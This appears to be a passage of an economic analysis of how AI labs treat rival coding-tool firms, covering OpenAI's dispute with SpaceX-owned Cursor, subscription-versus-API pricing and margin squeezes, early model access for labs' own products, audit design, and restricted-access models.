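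Musk replied, "I couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the companies were trying to resolve the matter. He added that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

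The shutoff did not happen. On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build the same week. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their answers, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Neither company described the protections in detail.

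### What the notice could have done to Cursor

Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Cursor had a reason to play down the loss, but it had good alternatives. Claude, Gemini and Grok would have stayed in Cursor's model menu, as tbreak pointed out. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, but this would have raised their costs, since they would have had to pay OpenAI separately, at standard prices, for usage that their Cursor plan used to include.

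To return to the earlier example, suppose Cursor has 100,000 users and 5% of traffic means that 5,000 of them rely on OpenAI's models. OpenAI earns $10 a month on each through the API and would earn $30 on each one who moved to Codex. A cut-off would cost OpenAI $50,000 a month in API income, so it would pay only if at least 1,667 of the 5,000 moved to Codex. At that break-even point, Cursor would lose less than 2% of its users. OpenAI could make a small profit this way, but it could not do much damage to Cursor, which would lose only 5% of its users even if all 5,000 moved.

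Traffic in August is a poor guide to how much losing future models could hurt Cursor, though. If Astra had been much better at programming than anything else on Cursor's menu, programmers who wanted it would have had a strong reason to try Codex. Withholding future models seems to be the part of the notice that OpenAI carried out, since in December it presented Astra's arrival in the editor as new. The number of users Cursor lost in the meantime is not public.

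OpenAI supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including while it built Codex into a competitor, and gave notice only when SpaceX took over. Rivalry between the two coding tools therefore can't explain the timing, although a lab protecting its own application would also withhold its newest model from Cursor while offering it in Codex.

The idea that labs refuse to supply rival labs explains the timing better, but it doesn't explain the outcome for Cursor. OpenAI agreed in December to resume normal supply to Cursor and add its newest models, even though SpaceX still owned both Cursor and Grok. Anthropic, by contrast, restored Windsurf's supply only after OpenAI was no longer the buyer.

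Concern about copying and misuse explains both why the dispute began, when Cursor got a new owner with a record of distillation, and why new protections settled it. It fits less well with OpenAI's willingness to leave its older models in Cursor for another 76 days and to let developers use their own keys after that, since SpaceX might have been able to collect the models' answers either way. OpenAI may have thought the older models were less worth copying, or expected the volume to be small.

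Two other motives are hard to rule out. One is hostility, since Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May, and the companies' leaders had attacked each other in public for years. OpenAI may also have used the notice to bargain. A supplier whose right to cancel is about to expire can use it to demand better terms, and OpenAI did get stronger protections. Whether it also got a higher price is not public.

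OpenAI reversed its refusal after 96 days, which fits Hart and Tirole's doubts about such promises. Customers apparently can't treat even a public, emphatic announcement as final. Cursor still had to plan for losing the models, and that uncertainty harms a customer even when the supplier changes its mind. European law does little about this. Constantin notes that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those a provider cuts off.

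### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Cursor is the best test of whether labs cut off customers to protect their own applications. It competed directly with Claude Code while relying heavily on Claude, and under the broad reading of Anthropic's terms, its whole business was a breach. Yet Anthropic kept supplying Cursor as it grew, and offered it more capacity when OpenAI threatened to withdraw.

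By cutting off Cursor, Anthropic would give up a large and certain income for an uncertain one. Suppose Claude handled half of Cursor's traffic. Under the same assumptions as before, a cut-off would cost Anthropic $500,000 a month, ten times what OpenAI stood to lose, and would be profitable only if at least 16,667 of the 50,000 affected users moved to Claude Code. Many might, since they had chosen Claude, but they could instead stay in an editor they already knew and use GPT, Gemini or Grok. Cursor was among the largest buyers of other companies' models, according to Crowdfund Insider. Some makers of other coding tools that run on Claude would also move work to another lab in case they were cut off next.

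OpenAI's notice gave Anthropic another reason to supply Cursor, because every Cursor programmer who could no longer choose a GPT model was a possible Claude user. When several labs compete to supply an application firm, one lab's refusal can make the firm a more valuable customer for the others.

Anthropic's treatment of Cursor isn't fully consistent with its treatment of Windsurf. If it was odd to sell Claude to a company that OpenAI was about to own, it should have been just as odd to sell it to a company that xAI's owner had bought, particularly as Anthropic had blocked xAI's engineers seven months earlier. Who uses the model may partly explain why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from xAI, since Cursor's customers are mostly outside programmers and xAI's engineers were building a competing model. It doesn't explain the difference from Windsurf, whose customers were also outside programmers.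 Shah and Kalia mention that Anthropic had an ongoing partnership with SpaceX, which it would have put at risk by cutting off Cursor. It had no such partnership with OpenAI.

In all four cut-offs, the customer was a rival lab or was owned, or expected to be owned, by one. None targeted an independent application firm merely because its product competed with the supplier's. Ties to a rival lab have therefore been nearly necessary for a public cut-off but not sufficient, as SpaceX's Cursor shows.

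These cases are good evidence about total foreclosure by the best-known labs, but weak evidence about anything else. Journalists report on Cursor and Windsurf because programmers know them. A ten-person start-up that lost its API access would have trouble getting the same attention, and might not want its own customers to know. Higher prices, lower rate limits and slower answers involve no announcement for journalists to report, so a lab that wanted to weaken an independent rival would have good reason to prefer them to a cut-off.

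The cut-offs seem likely to affect who buys application firms. An editor that offers several labs' models is attractive partly because programmers can switch among them. If one lab buys the editor, the others may withdraw their models, leaving the buyer with a less useful product than it paid for. OpenAI would have faced this problem with Windsurf, and SpaceX spent more than three months resolving it for Cursor. Cognition, which had no frontier model of its own, got Windsurf's access to Claude back at once. A start-up built on several labs' models may therefore be worth more to its existing owners, or to a buyer that doesn't compete with those labs, than to any one lab.

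## Subscription prices set against API prices

Cursor kept its access to Claude, but that access is worth less if Anthropic sells the same model more cheaply inside Claude Code. A programmer with a $200 Claude subscription can use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month at Anthropic's API list prices. A rival paying those prices would lose money on anyone who used that much for $200. Probably few subscribers do, so the effect on rivals depends on how much subscribers use and what their usage costs Anthropic.

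### What a subscription can buy

The API-equivalent value of a subscription is what the subscriber's usage would have cost at the provider's published API prices. Forbes obtained an early estimate for Claude Code made by Cursor, a competitor. Cursor's analysts thought a $200 subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. Another person who had seen spending analyses put the 2026 figure at about $5,000. Neither estimate came with a published method.

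The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the limits directly in June 2026. It bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription, ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and priced the tokens at API list prices. Codesota (2026), which used the results to simulate the labs' costs, lists them by plan:

| Plan | Monthly price | Most a subscriber could use, at API prices | Multiple of the price |
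|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20 |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 40 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 70 |

The $8,000 figure for Claude may be too high. It is exactly 20 times the Pro figure, but the "20x" in the plan's name described the limit for each five-hour session, not for the week. Subscribers suing Anthropic over the difference calculated that the $200 plan gives only six times Pro's weekly usage for one Claude model, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. In November a federal judge let their claims of breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation go ahead. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* now puts the weekly limit at ten times Pro's, which would make the plan worth $4,000 if Pro is still worth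 $400. Anthropic renamed the plan Ultra in October without changing its weekly allowance, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), but it may have changed the allowance between June and October.

In October, SemiAnalysis measured the plans again with a finer method. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, sent requests made up almost entirely of one type of token and recorded how far the usage meter moved. They found that a plan's value depends on which models and token types are used, because the meter weights them differently from the API price list. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about their results, reports that a $200 Claude plan bought about $2,485 of Fable 5.1 at API prices before reaching that model's cap, which is half the plan's allowance. A $200 ChatGPT plan bought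 about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra. On the cheaper models that most people use for everyday work, Claude plans gave about five times as much as ChatGPT plans.

The fall from $14,000 to $2,897 in four months is partly because OpenAI halved the allowance on its $200 plan in September. But a plan's API-equivalent value can also fall when API prices do. When OpenAI lowered the API price of GPT-6.1 Sol and left the token limits alone, the API-equivalent value of its plans dropped, although subscribers could do as much work with Sol as before.

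### What subscribers use

Across Anthropic's enterprise customers, Claude Code costs about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and 90% of users stay below $30 a day, according to the company's *Manage costs effectively*. Unlike subscribers on a flat fee, these customers pay by the token, so they have a reason to limit usage.

Enthusiasts use much more. The programmer Simon Willison, a self-described "moderately heavy user", pays $100 a month each for a Claude plan and a ChatGPT plan. He reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026) that in 30 days he used $1,199.79 worth of Claude Code and $980.37 worth of Codex. Zitron's *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out* lists more than 30 cases from 2025 of subscribers whose usage was worth at least twice what they paid, in some cases thousands of dollars. These subscribers chose to post their totals online,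 and Zitron warned that they were not a representative sample.

Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to answer requests. If the share is 40%, other customers provide 90% of the revenue and use 60% of the computing, so a dollar of subscription revenue uses six times as much computing as a dollar from anyone else. If subscribers and API customers use a similar mix of models and tokens, the average subscriber gets roughly $6 of usage, at API prices, for every dollar paid.

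### The margin-squeeze test

To test for a margin squeeze, a competition economist asks whether the provider's own application business could make a profit if it had to buy tokens at the prices its rivals pay. For a subscription, the calculation is

what is left = monthly fee − usage at API prices − other costs of running the application

If the result is negative, an equally efficient rival can't match the fee. Using the provider's own computing cost instead of API prices tests whether the provider itself is selling at a loss.

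Anthropic doesn't publish its computing costs, but SemiAnalysis has estimated when the plans break even. TechSpot reported that Anthropic breaks even on Claude Pro and the $100 Max plan when subscribers use about 20% of the limit, and that OpenAI starts to lose money on its $20 and $100 plans at 11.4%. On all four plans, the break-even subscriber uses about $4 of tokens, at API prices, for each dollar of the fee, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that computing costs about a quarter of the API price.

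The $5,000 estimate for Claude Code was probably calculated at API prices rather than Anthropic's actual cost. If it were Anthropic's cost, the usage would be worth about $20,000 at API prices, more than twice what SemiAnalysis could get out of the plan in June.

The next table applies both tests to the $100 Claude plan. The average user is Anthropic's typical enterprise developer, the heavy user uses about as much as Willison, and the maximum user reaches the limit that SemiAnalysis found in June. The table leaves out staff, sales and other costs, so actual results would be worse for everyone. Because the cost estimate is uncertain, the last column shows the results if computing costs only a tenth of the API price.

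| User | Monthly usage at API prices | Left for a rival paying API prices | Left for Anthropic if computing costs a quarter of API prices | Left for Anthropic if it costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $200 | −$100 | +$50 | +$80 |
| Heavy | $1,200 | −$1,100 | −$200 | −$20 |
| Maximum | $2,000 | −$1,900 | −$400 | −$100 |

A rival would lose money on all three. To break even, it would need a 50% discount from Anthropic for the average user and a 92% discount for the heavy user. What Cursor pays is not public, but Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* lists the typical API discount in Anthropic's older enterprise contracts as 10% to 15%.

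Margins depend on the fee as much as on usage. On a $200 plan, a rival would break even on the average user, and Anthropic would keep $150. The same user could also fit within the June limits of the $20 Pro plan, where the rival would lose $180 and Anthropic would lose $30.

In an extreme chip shortage, every token a subscriber uses is one that Anthropic could have sold through the API, so Anthropic loses as much on a heavy subscriber as the rival does.

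### Why the mix of users decides the answer

Neither company sells to only one kind of user, so what matters is the average. On a $100 plan, a rival paying API prices breaks even if its average subscriber uses $100 a month. Anthropic, with computing at a quarter of API prices, breaks even at $400. Between those two points Anthropic makes money at a fee that no reseller paying list prices could match. This table shows three possible groups of 100 subscribers:

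| Light users ($20 a month) | Average users ($200) | Heavy users ($1,200) | Average usage | Left for the rival, per subscriber | Left for Anthropic, per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 | 2 | $76 | +$24 | +$81 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | $310 | −$210 | +$22.50 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | $546 | −$446 | −$36.50 |

The first group creates no squeeze. The second squeezes the rival without any loss to Anthropic, and the third causes both companies to lose money. If subscribers get an estimated $6 of usage for each dollar they pay, average usage on this plan would be $600. The rival would then lose $500 per subscriber and Anthropic $50. Anthropic's loss is modest and would disappear if computing cost a sixth of the API price.

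A rival can't count on attracting the same mix of light and heavy users as Anthropic. Heavy users gain the most from a generous allowance, so they will tend to choose Claude Code. The rival may be left with light users, who cost little to serve. This helps it survive, but as a smaller company without the programmers who use these tools most. The rival can also limit how much usage it includes, or use a cheaper model. Cursor has done both. It developed its Composer models from open-weight ones, and The Decoder describes them as much cheaper for Cursor to run than Anthropic's large models.

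### Cursor's new prices in June 2025

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 plan included 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. A request could be a one-line question or an hour of work on a large project. On June 16, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of usage at API prices and introduced a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage. Many customers didn't understand the change and ran up large bills. Cursor offered refunds and explained that newer models could use far more tokens on one request, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Willison (2025) suspected in *Cursor* that the company had been losing money on customers who knew how to get the most out of each request.

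Zitron blames Anthropic, which introduced new service tiers for API customers on May 30, eight days after releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. He says the tiers raised costs for Cursor, Anthropic's largest API customer, and forced it to change its prices. The timing fits Cursor's explanation equally well, because the new models came out the same month. Cursor's invoices would settle the question by showing whether the price it paid per token went up after May 30, as Zitron's account implies, or stayed about the same while the number of tokens per request rose, as Cursor's implies.

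Even if Zitron is right, Anthropic may not have meant to weaken Cursor. Zitron thought Anthropic was most likely motivated by a shortage of computing capacity or cash. A supplier short of either would naturally start with its largest customer.

The new prices moved the cost of heavy use from Cursor to its customers, who still complain about it. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a collection of online comments from that autumn, quotes a subscriber to Cursor's $200 plan who used about 21% of a month's allowance on one small task with Opus 5.5. Unhappy customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, but this complaint is to be expected when a company resells usage at API prices.

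### Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses

For a while, some competitors of Claude Code avoided the price squeeze. Subscribers could log in to an outside harness, such as OpenCode or Cline, with a Claude account and use their subscription's allowance there, so tokens cost them the same as in Claude Code.

Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans in outside harnesses in stages. In January 2026 it changed a setting on its servers, and OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In February it revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to Claude Code and the Claude website, according to *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜. On April 4 it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, and that it would apply the same rule to all other outside harnesses within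 weeks.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can browse the web, answer messages and manage a calendar without supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that people were running an estimated 135,000 copies of it. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use OpenClaw through their Claude subscriptions, so they had to pay for each token to keep using it with Claude. It gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered up to 30% off usage they bought in advance.

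Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that capacity was limited. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* adds that heavy agents can leave less capacity for everyday users. The weekly limit caps what a subscriber can cost Anthropic, but the company can afford a generous limit only if few people reach it, and an agent that runs day and night reaches it every week. By SemiAnalysis's June figures, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses 5% of the limit costs Anthropic about $100 a month, and one who uses all of it costs $2,000.

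Prompt caching may have been another reason for the ban. A sample session in Anthropic's documentation reads 940,000 of its 991,000 input tokens from the cache and costs $0.55. Without the cache it would cost about $3.05. An outside harness that keeps changing the earlier part of the prompt would lose much of that saving, and Anthropic can't fix another developer's software. This is a weaker reason for a ban than always-on use, because the subscription meter counts some types of token more heavily than others, so a wasteful harness should also use up the subscriber's allowance faster.

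OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February. He and an investor, Dave Morin, asked Anthropic to reconsider, and they say they got only a week's delay. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness before it moved to "lock out open source". Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post by a developer who prefers OpenCode, argues that Anthropic has less reason to improve Claude Code when subscribers can't use their allowance elsewhere.

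The critics have a point about the coding tools. Limited capacity is a good reason to restrict agents that run all night, but a programmer typing into OpenCode uses Claude in much the same way as one typing into Claude Code. Claude Code can also run scheduled tasks unattended. A rule against unattended use, applied to every company's tools, would have dealt with the shortage.

The effect on competition is large for heavy users. Willison's month of Claude use cost $100 in Claude Code, but the same tokens would have cost about $1,200 in an outside harness. OpenCode can be better than Claude Code and still lose Willison as a customer, since few improvements to a harness are worth $1,100 a month.

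Anthropic has since tried to compromise. In June it announced that outside tools and its own software for automated use would both draw on a separate monthly credit, then suspended the plan two hours later. By the autumn it was giving Max subscribers $100 or $200 a month to spend on the API, depending on their plan, according to its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. They can use the credit to build their own applications, but not in interactive Claude Code. A $100 credit would cover about a twelfth of Willison's usage.

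### Metered prices for large companies

For large companies, much of the gap between subscription and API prices has closed. Anthropic's enterprise plan used to include a usage allowance, but now costs $20 a month per developer, plus API prices for all usage. Forrester dates the change to May 2026, but Willison cites an Anthropic spokesperson who dated it to November 2025. Existing customers learned of it when they renewed their contracts, which may explain the difference. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026.

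Under these terms, a company whose developers each use $200 of tokens a month pays Anthropic $220 per developer. A rival that buys the same tokens at list price and also charges $220 has $20 left to pay for its application. That margin is thin, but a negotiated 10% discount on tokens would double it to $40. The Decoder reports that Cursor makes a profit on its business plans and loses money on its consumer plans, which is consistent with these figures.

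Subscription limits for individuals have both risen and fallen. In May 2026 Anthropic temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, then extended the promotion several times. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives August 19 as the end date, but the higher limits lasted into September. Anthropic then made half of the increase permanent, which left the limits 25% above their original level and 17% below their promotional level, as paddo (2026) explains in *The Raise That Is a Cut*. Megalaa and colleagues think OpenAI's habit of resetting its customers' limits early helped Codex grow and forced Anthropic to abandon several planned cuts.

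Anthropic also restricts subscribers' use of Fable, its strongest model. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan must buy separate credits for it, and Max and Ultra subscribers can spend only half their weekly allowance on it. Pro subscribers therefore pay about as much for Fable in Claude Code as in any other tool, so the price squeeze on competing tools at that tier comes mainly from Anthropic's cheaper models.

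### Four explanations for cheap subscriptions

A low subscription price could be ordinary flat-rate pricing, which works, as with gym memberships, because light users pay for more than they use. Flat-rate pricing would explain why Anthropic objects to always-on agents, which use their full allowance every week. If it is the whole explanation, the average subscriber's fee should cover the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest that the average Claude subscriber's fee falls short, but a small error in the cost figure could erase the gap. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how its subscribers' usage is distributed and what it costs to serve.

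Alternatively, the labs may accept a loss for a time to win customers, as Megalaa and colleagues believe. Cursor also loses money on consumer plans, though it has no power over the supply of models, so losses alone don't show an attempt to exclude anyone. Suppose Anthropic loses $50 a month on a subscriber, or $600 a year. An enterprise developer who uses $200 of tokens a month earns Anthropic about $150 after computing costs, or $1,800 a year. The subsidy breaks even if one subscriber in three persuades an employer to buy a year of Claude Code for one developer. Data on how many subscribers' employers become customers would show whether Anthropic could reasonably expect this.

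Predatory pricing would be hard here. If Anthropic drove out Cursor and then doubled its fees, programmers could move to Codex, and SpaceX can afford to keep Cursor going. Willison suggested that few programmers can justify two $200 subscriptions, so they stop looking at alternatives once they have chosen one, which might help a predator. Heavy users have already had to pay more in 2026, but Cursor was still a strong competitor at the time, so the increase looks more like the end of a promotion than a predator raising prices after removing a rival. The best evidence of predation would be internal forecasts that showed a profit only if rivals left the market.

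Anthropic can create a margin squeeze by keeping its API price high compared with its subscription price, even if it doesn't lose money and its rivals stay in the market. Some of the gap between the two prices comes from the double markup that integration removes. If computing costs a quarter of API prices, a subscription could provide usage worth four times its fee at API prices without a loss. Anthropic's recent changes have narrowed the gap a little. When it cut the API price of Opus in the autumn, it didn't raise subscribers' Opus limits enough to keep the dollar value of their plans the same. To test for a squeeze, a competition authority would need to compare the prices that Cursor and other rivals actually pay, including private discounts, with the prices paid by similar customers that don't compete with Claude Code.

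The financial reports Anthropic and OpenAI must publish before going public may show their overall costs, but probably not their contracts with rivals. Usage data could be more informative. When Anthropic cut its weekly limits in September, some heavy users probably looked for another tool. If they went mostly to Codex, labs are using subscriptions mainly to compete with each other. If they went to Cursor and other firms that buy Claude through the API, cheap subscriptions had been keeping customers away from those firms.

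## Better or earlier models for the provider's own use

Even if Anthropic charged Cursor and its own subscribers the same price per token, Cursor could still lose customers to Claude Code. Claude Code might run the same model faster, get a new model sooner, or run a stronger model that Anthropic doesn't sell to Cursor. Programmers comparing the two tools would notice that Claude Code worked better, without seeing that the difference came from its access to models.

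### Speed, limits and features

As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no systematic public measurements comparing how providers serve their own applications with how they serve API customers, and no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Outsiders have to rely on what providers announce, and those announcements don't always favour the provider's own tools.

On February 3, 2026, OpenAI sped up GPT-5.2 and its coding version by about 40% for API customers, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Two days later it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and sped it up by 25% for users of its own tool, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). API customers couldn't yet buy the new model.

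Some application firms may also get better service than others. In August 2026 OpenAI offered a service that ran one of its models up to 14 times faster than normal, but only to "select customers", whom it didn't name. It opened the service to API customers in general about seven weeks later, starting with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A coding tool with the faster service in those weeks would have had an advantage over one without it.

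Subscription and API rate limits are hard to compare because a subscription limit caps one person's use, while an API limit caps the combined use of all an application firm's customers. High demand can therefore slow the service for every customer.

OpenAI has sometimes released new features in Codex before adding them to its API. By September 2025 Codex could shorten a long conversation so that the model could keep working, and OpenAI added an API function for this in December. Rivals could copy the method in the meantime because Codex's command-line tool is open source. In September 2026 OpenAI also began selling a managed version of the Codex harness through its API.

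### Models that reached Codex before the API

OpenAI's release dates are better evidence, because they are public and exact:

| Model | Available in Codex | Available through the API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | September 15, 2025 | September 23, 2025 | 8 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | February 24, 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 1 day |

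OpenAI also kept GPT-5.2-Codex inside Codex until January 14, 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.2 Codex to developers through the Responses API* reported.

A 19-day delay can take up most of the time before a model's provider releases a newer one. On March 5, OpenAI released its next frontier model, GPT-5.4, 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. Application firms could therefore sell GPT-5.3-Codex for only nine days before OpenAI replaced it.

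Programmers themselves didn't have to wait. OpenAI makes a Codex extension that works inside Cursor, so a Cursor user with a ChatGPT subscription could try GPT-5-Codex on the first day. OpenAI also lets people use their subscriptions in third-party software, which Anthropic mostly doesn't. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, Willison (2026) describes using his subscription to run GPT-5.5 through his own software on launch day. But these programmers were paying OpenAI for the new model, and Cursor couldn't sell it to them.

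OpenAI explained the GPT-5.5 delay by saying that "API deployments require different safeguards". This is plausible, because OpenAI controls the harness in Codex and knows whose account it is serving, but it may not know who wrote a request that comes through Cursor. The explanation fits GPT-5.3-Codex well, because OpenAI rated that model as its first high-risk model for cybersecurity and set up a system to send suspicious requests to an older model.

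Safety doesn't explain well why GPT-5-Codex came to the API later than to Codex. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) put the model in the same risk category for biology and chemistry as GPT-5, which OpenAI had already been selling through the API for more than a month. A likelier reason for the delay is that OpenAI had tuned the model for Codex. When it reached the API, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 Codex available in the API*, warned that it was "not a drop-in replacement for other models". Choi and Yi's theory suggests that a supplier can shut out rivals by designing an input around its own product, but here the harness that OpenAI had designed the model for was open source, so rivals could read its code.

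OpenAI's head starts over API customers seem to have shrunk. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to add ChatGPT subscribers and API customers over the following days. A week after the launch, the model was available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*.

Anthropic has given some of its closest rivals immediate access to new models. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin all had Claude 4 on launch day in May 2025, but Windsurf did not, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025).

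### An audit of service quality

Besanson proposes an audit that would compare a provider's own application with its API, but a difference in results might come from the software around the model.

Codex offers a way around this, because users can log in with either a ChatGPT subscription or an API key. A researcher could run the same tasks on the same model in the same harness, changing only the login. Any lasting difference would then come from how OpenAI serves the two kinds of account.

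That comparison would still miss a provider that slowed down only its rivals, because a researcher's API account looks like any other small customer's. The audit would therefore need Cursor or another competing firm to run the tasks on its own account, and a customer of similar size that doesn't compete with the provider to do the same.

The audit needs more tasks to detect smaller differences. The following estimates assume that speed varies by about 30% from one request to the next and that the provider's own application completes 60% of the tasks. They are the numbers of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

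| Difference | Pairs of requests needed to detect it in speed | Tasks per account needed to detect it in completion rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower, or 10 points fewer tasks completed | 140 | 380 |
| 5% slower, or 5 points fewer | 560 | 1,530 |
| 2% slower, or 2 points fewer | 3,500 | 9,500 |

At 30 tasks a day, an audit could detect a five-point difference in about seven weeks. If each task cost 69 cents, like the earlier coding session, the tokens would cost about $1,050 per account. The audit would still be cheap if real tasks cost ten times as much. Results from the same hour tend to be correlated because the same traffic affects them, so the researcher would have to spread the tasks over many days. The tasks should also be new so that the provider can't recognise them.

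Besanson suggests allowing a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because no audit can remove all the noise. An audit of this size could probably detect a gap that large. Finding a firm to take part may be harder, since a company that relies on Claude might not want to help investigate Anthropic. A competition authority could require both companies to provide the data.

### Claude Mythos Preview

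An audit of service quality can't help when the provider doesn't sell the model. When a provider gives a stronger model only to selected customers, economists call this tiered access. The best-known example began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, and gave it to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 named partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and security firms such as CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations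 got access.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The input price was five times what OpenAI set for GPT-5.5 the same month. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

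The restriction affected more than security work because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. Anthropic reported that it scored higher than any previous model on a variety of coding tests. For about two months, companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor, couldn't buy access to it, although their business had nothing to do with hacking.

Anthropic narrowed the restriction in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, but Anthropic sells Mythos only to vetted security and biology organisations. A company that makes coding or legal software therefore loses little without Mythos, though some may lose more than Anthropic intended because the safeguards also block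 harmless requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic began loosening some safeguards after customers complained about refusals.

The US government required some of Anthropic's access restrictions. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign application firm that lost access in those weeks lost it because of its people's nationality, regardless of what it sold.

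### OpenAI's restricted programmes

In February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security researchers apply for full access if the safeguards got in their way. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies in the programme.

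By August OpenAI was running a two-level programme called Daybreak. The first level gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code. The second requires separate approval and includes models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security testing.

GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model released in October, is available only to approved organisations for their own internal research. This condition limits who can use a risky model, but it also appears to stop companies from building Rosalind into research software they sell. The condition does not apply to OpenAI's own products.

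In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its most powerful general model, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model weeks later, in September, with added monitoring. OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor for longer, during their contract dispute.

### What a withheld model is worth

A provider can profit from a withheld model by running its own product on it. Anthropic's security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2, which most API customers can't buy. Unless Anthropic approves it for Mythos, a start-up selling a competing security tool has to use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards may block some of the work. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known flaws, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed found 81.3%.

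A provider's staff can also use a withheld model to build products that run on released ones. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than its released models at many internal tasks. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the Claude Code team was among them, it had better tools than Cursor's programmers could buy. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell, so it wasn't withholding the model for safety reasons.

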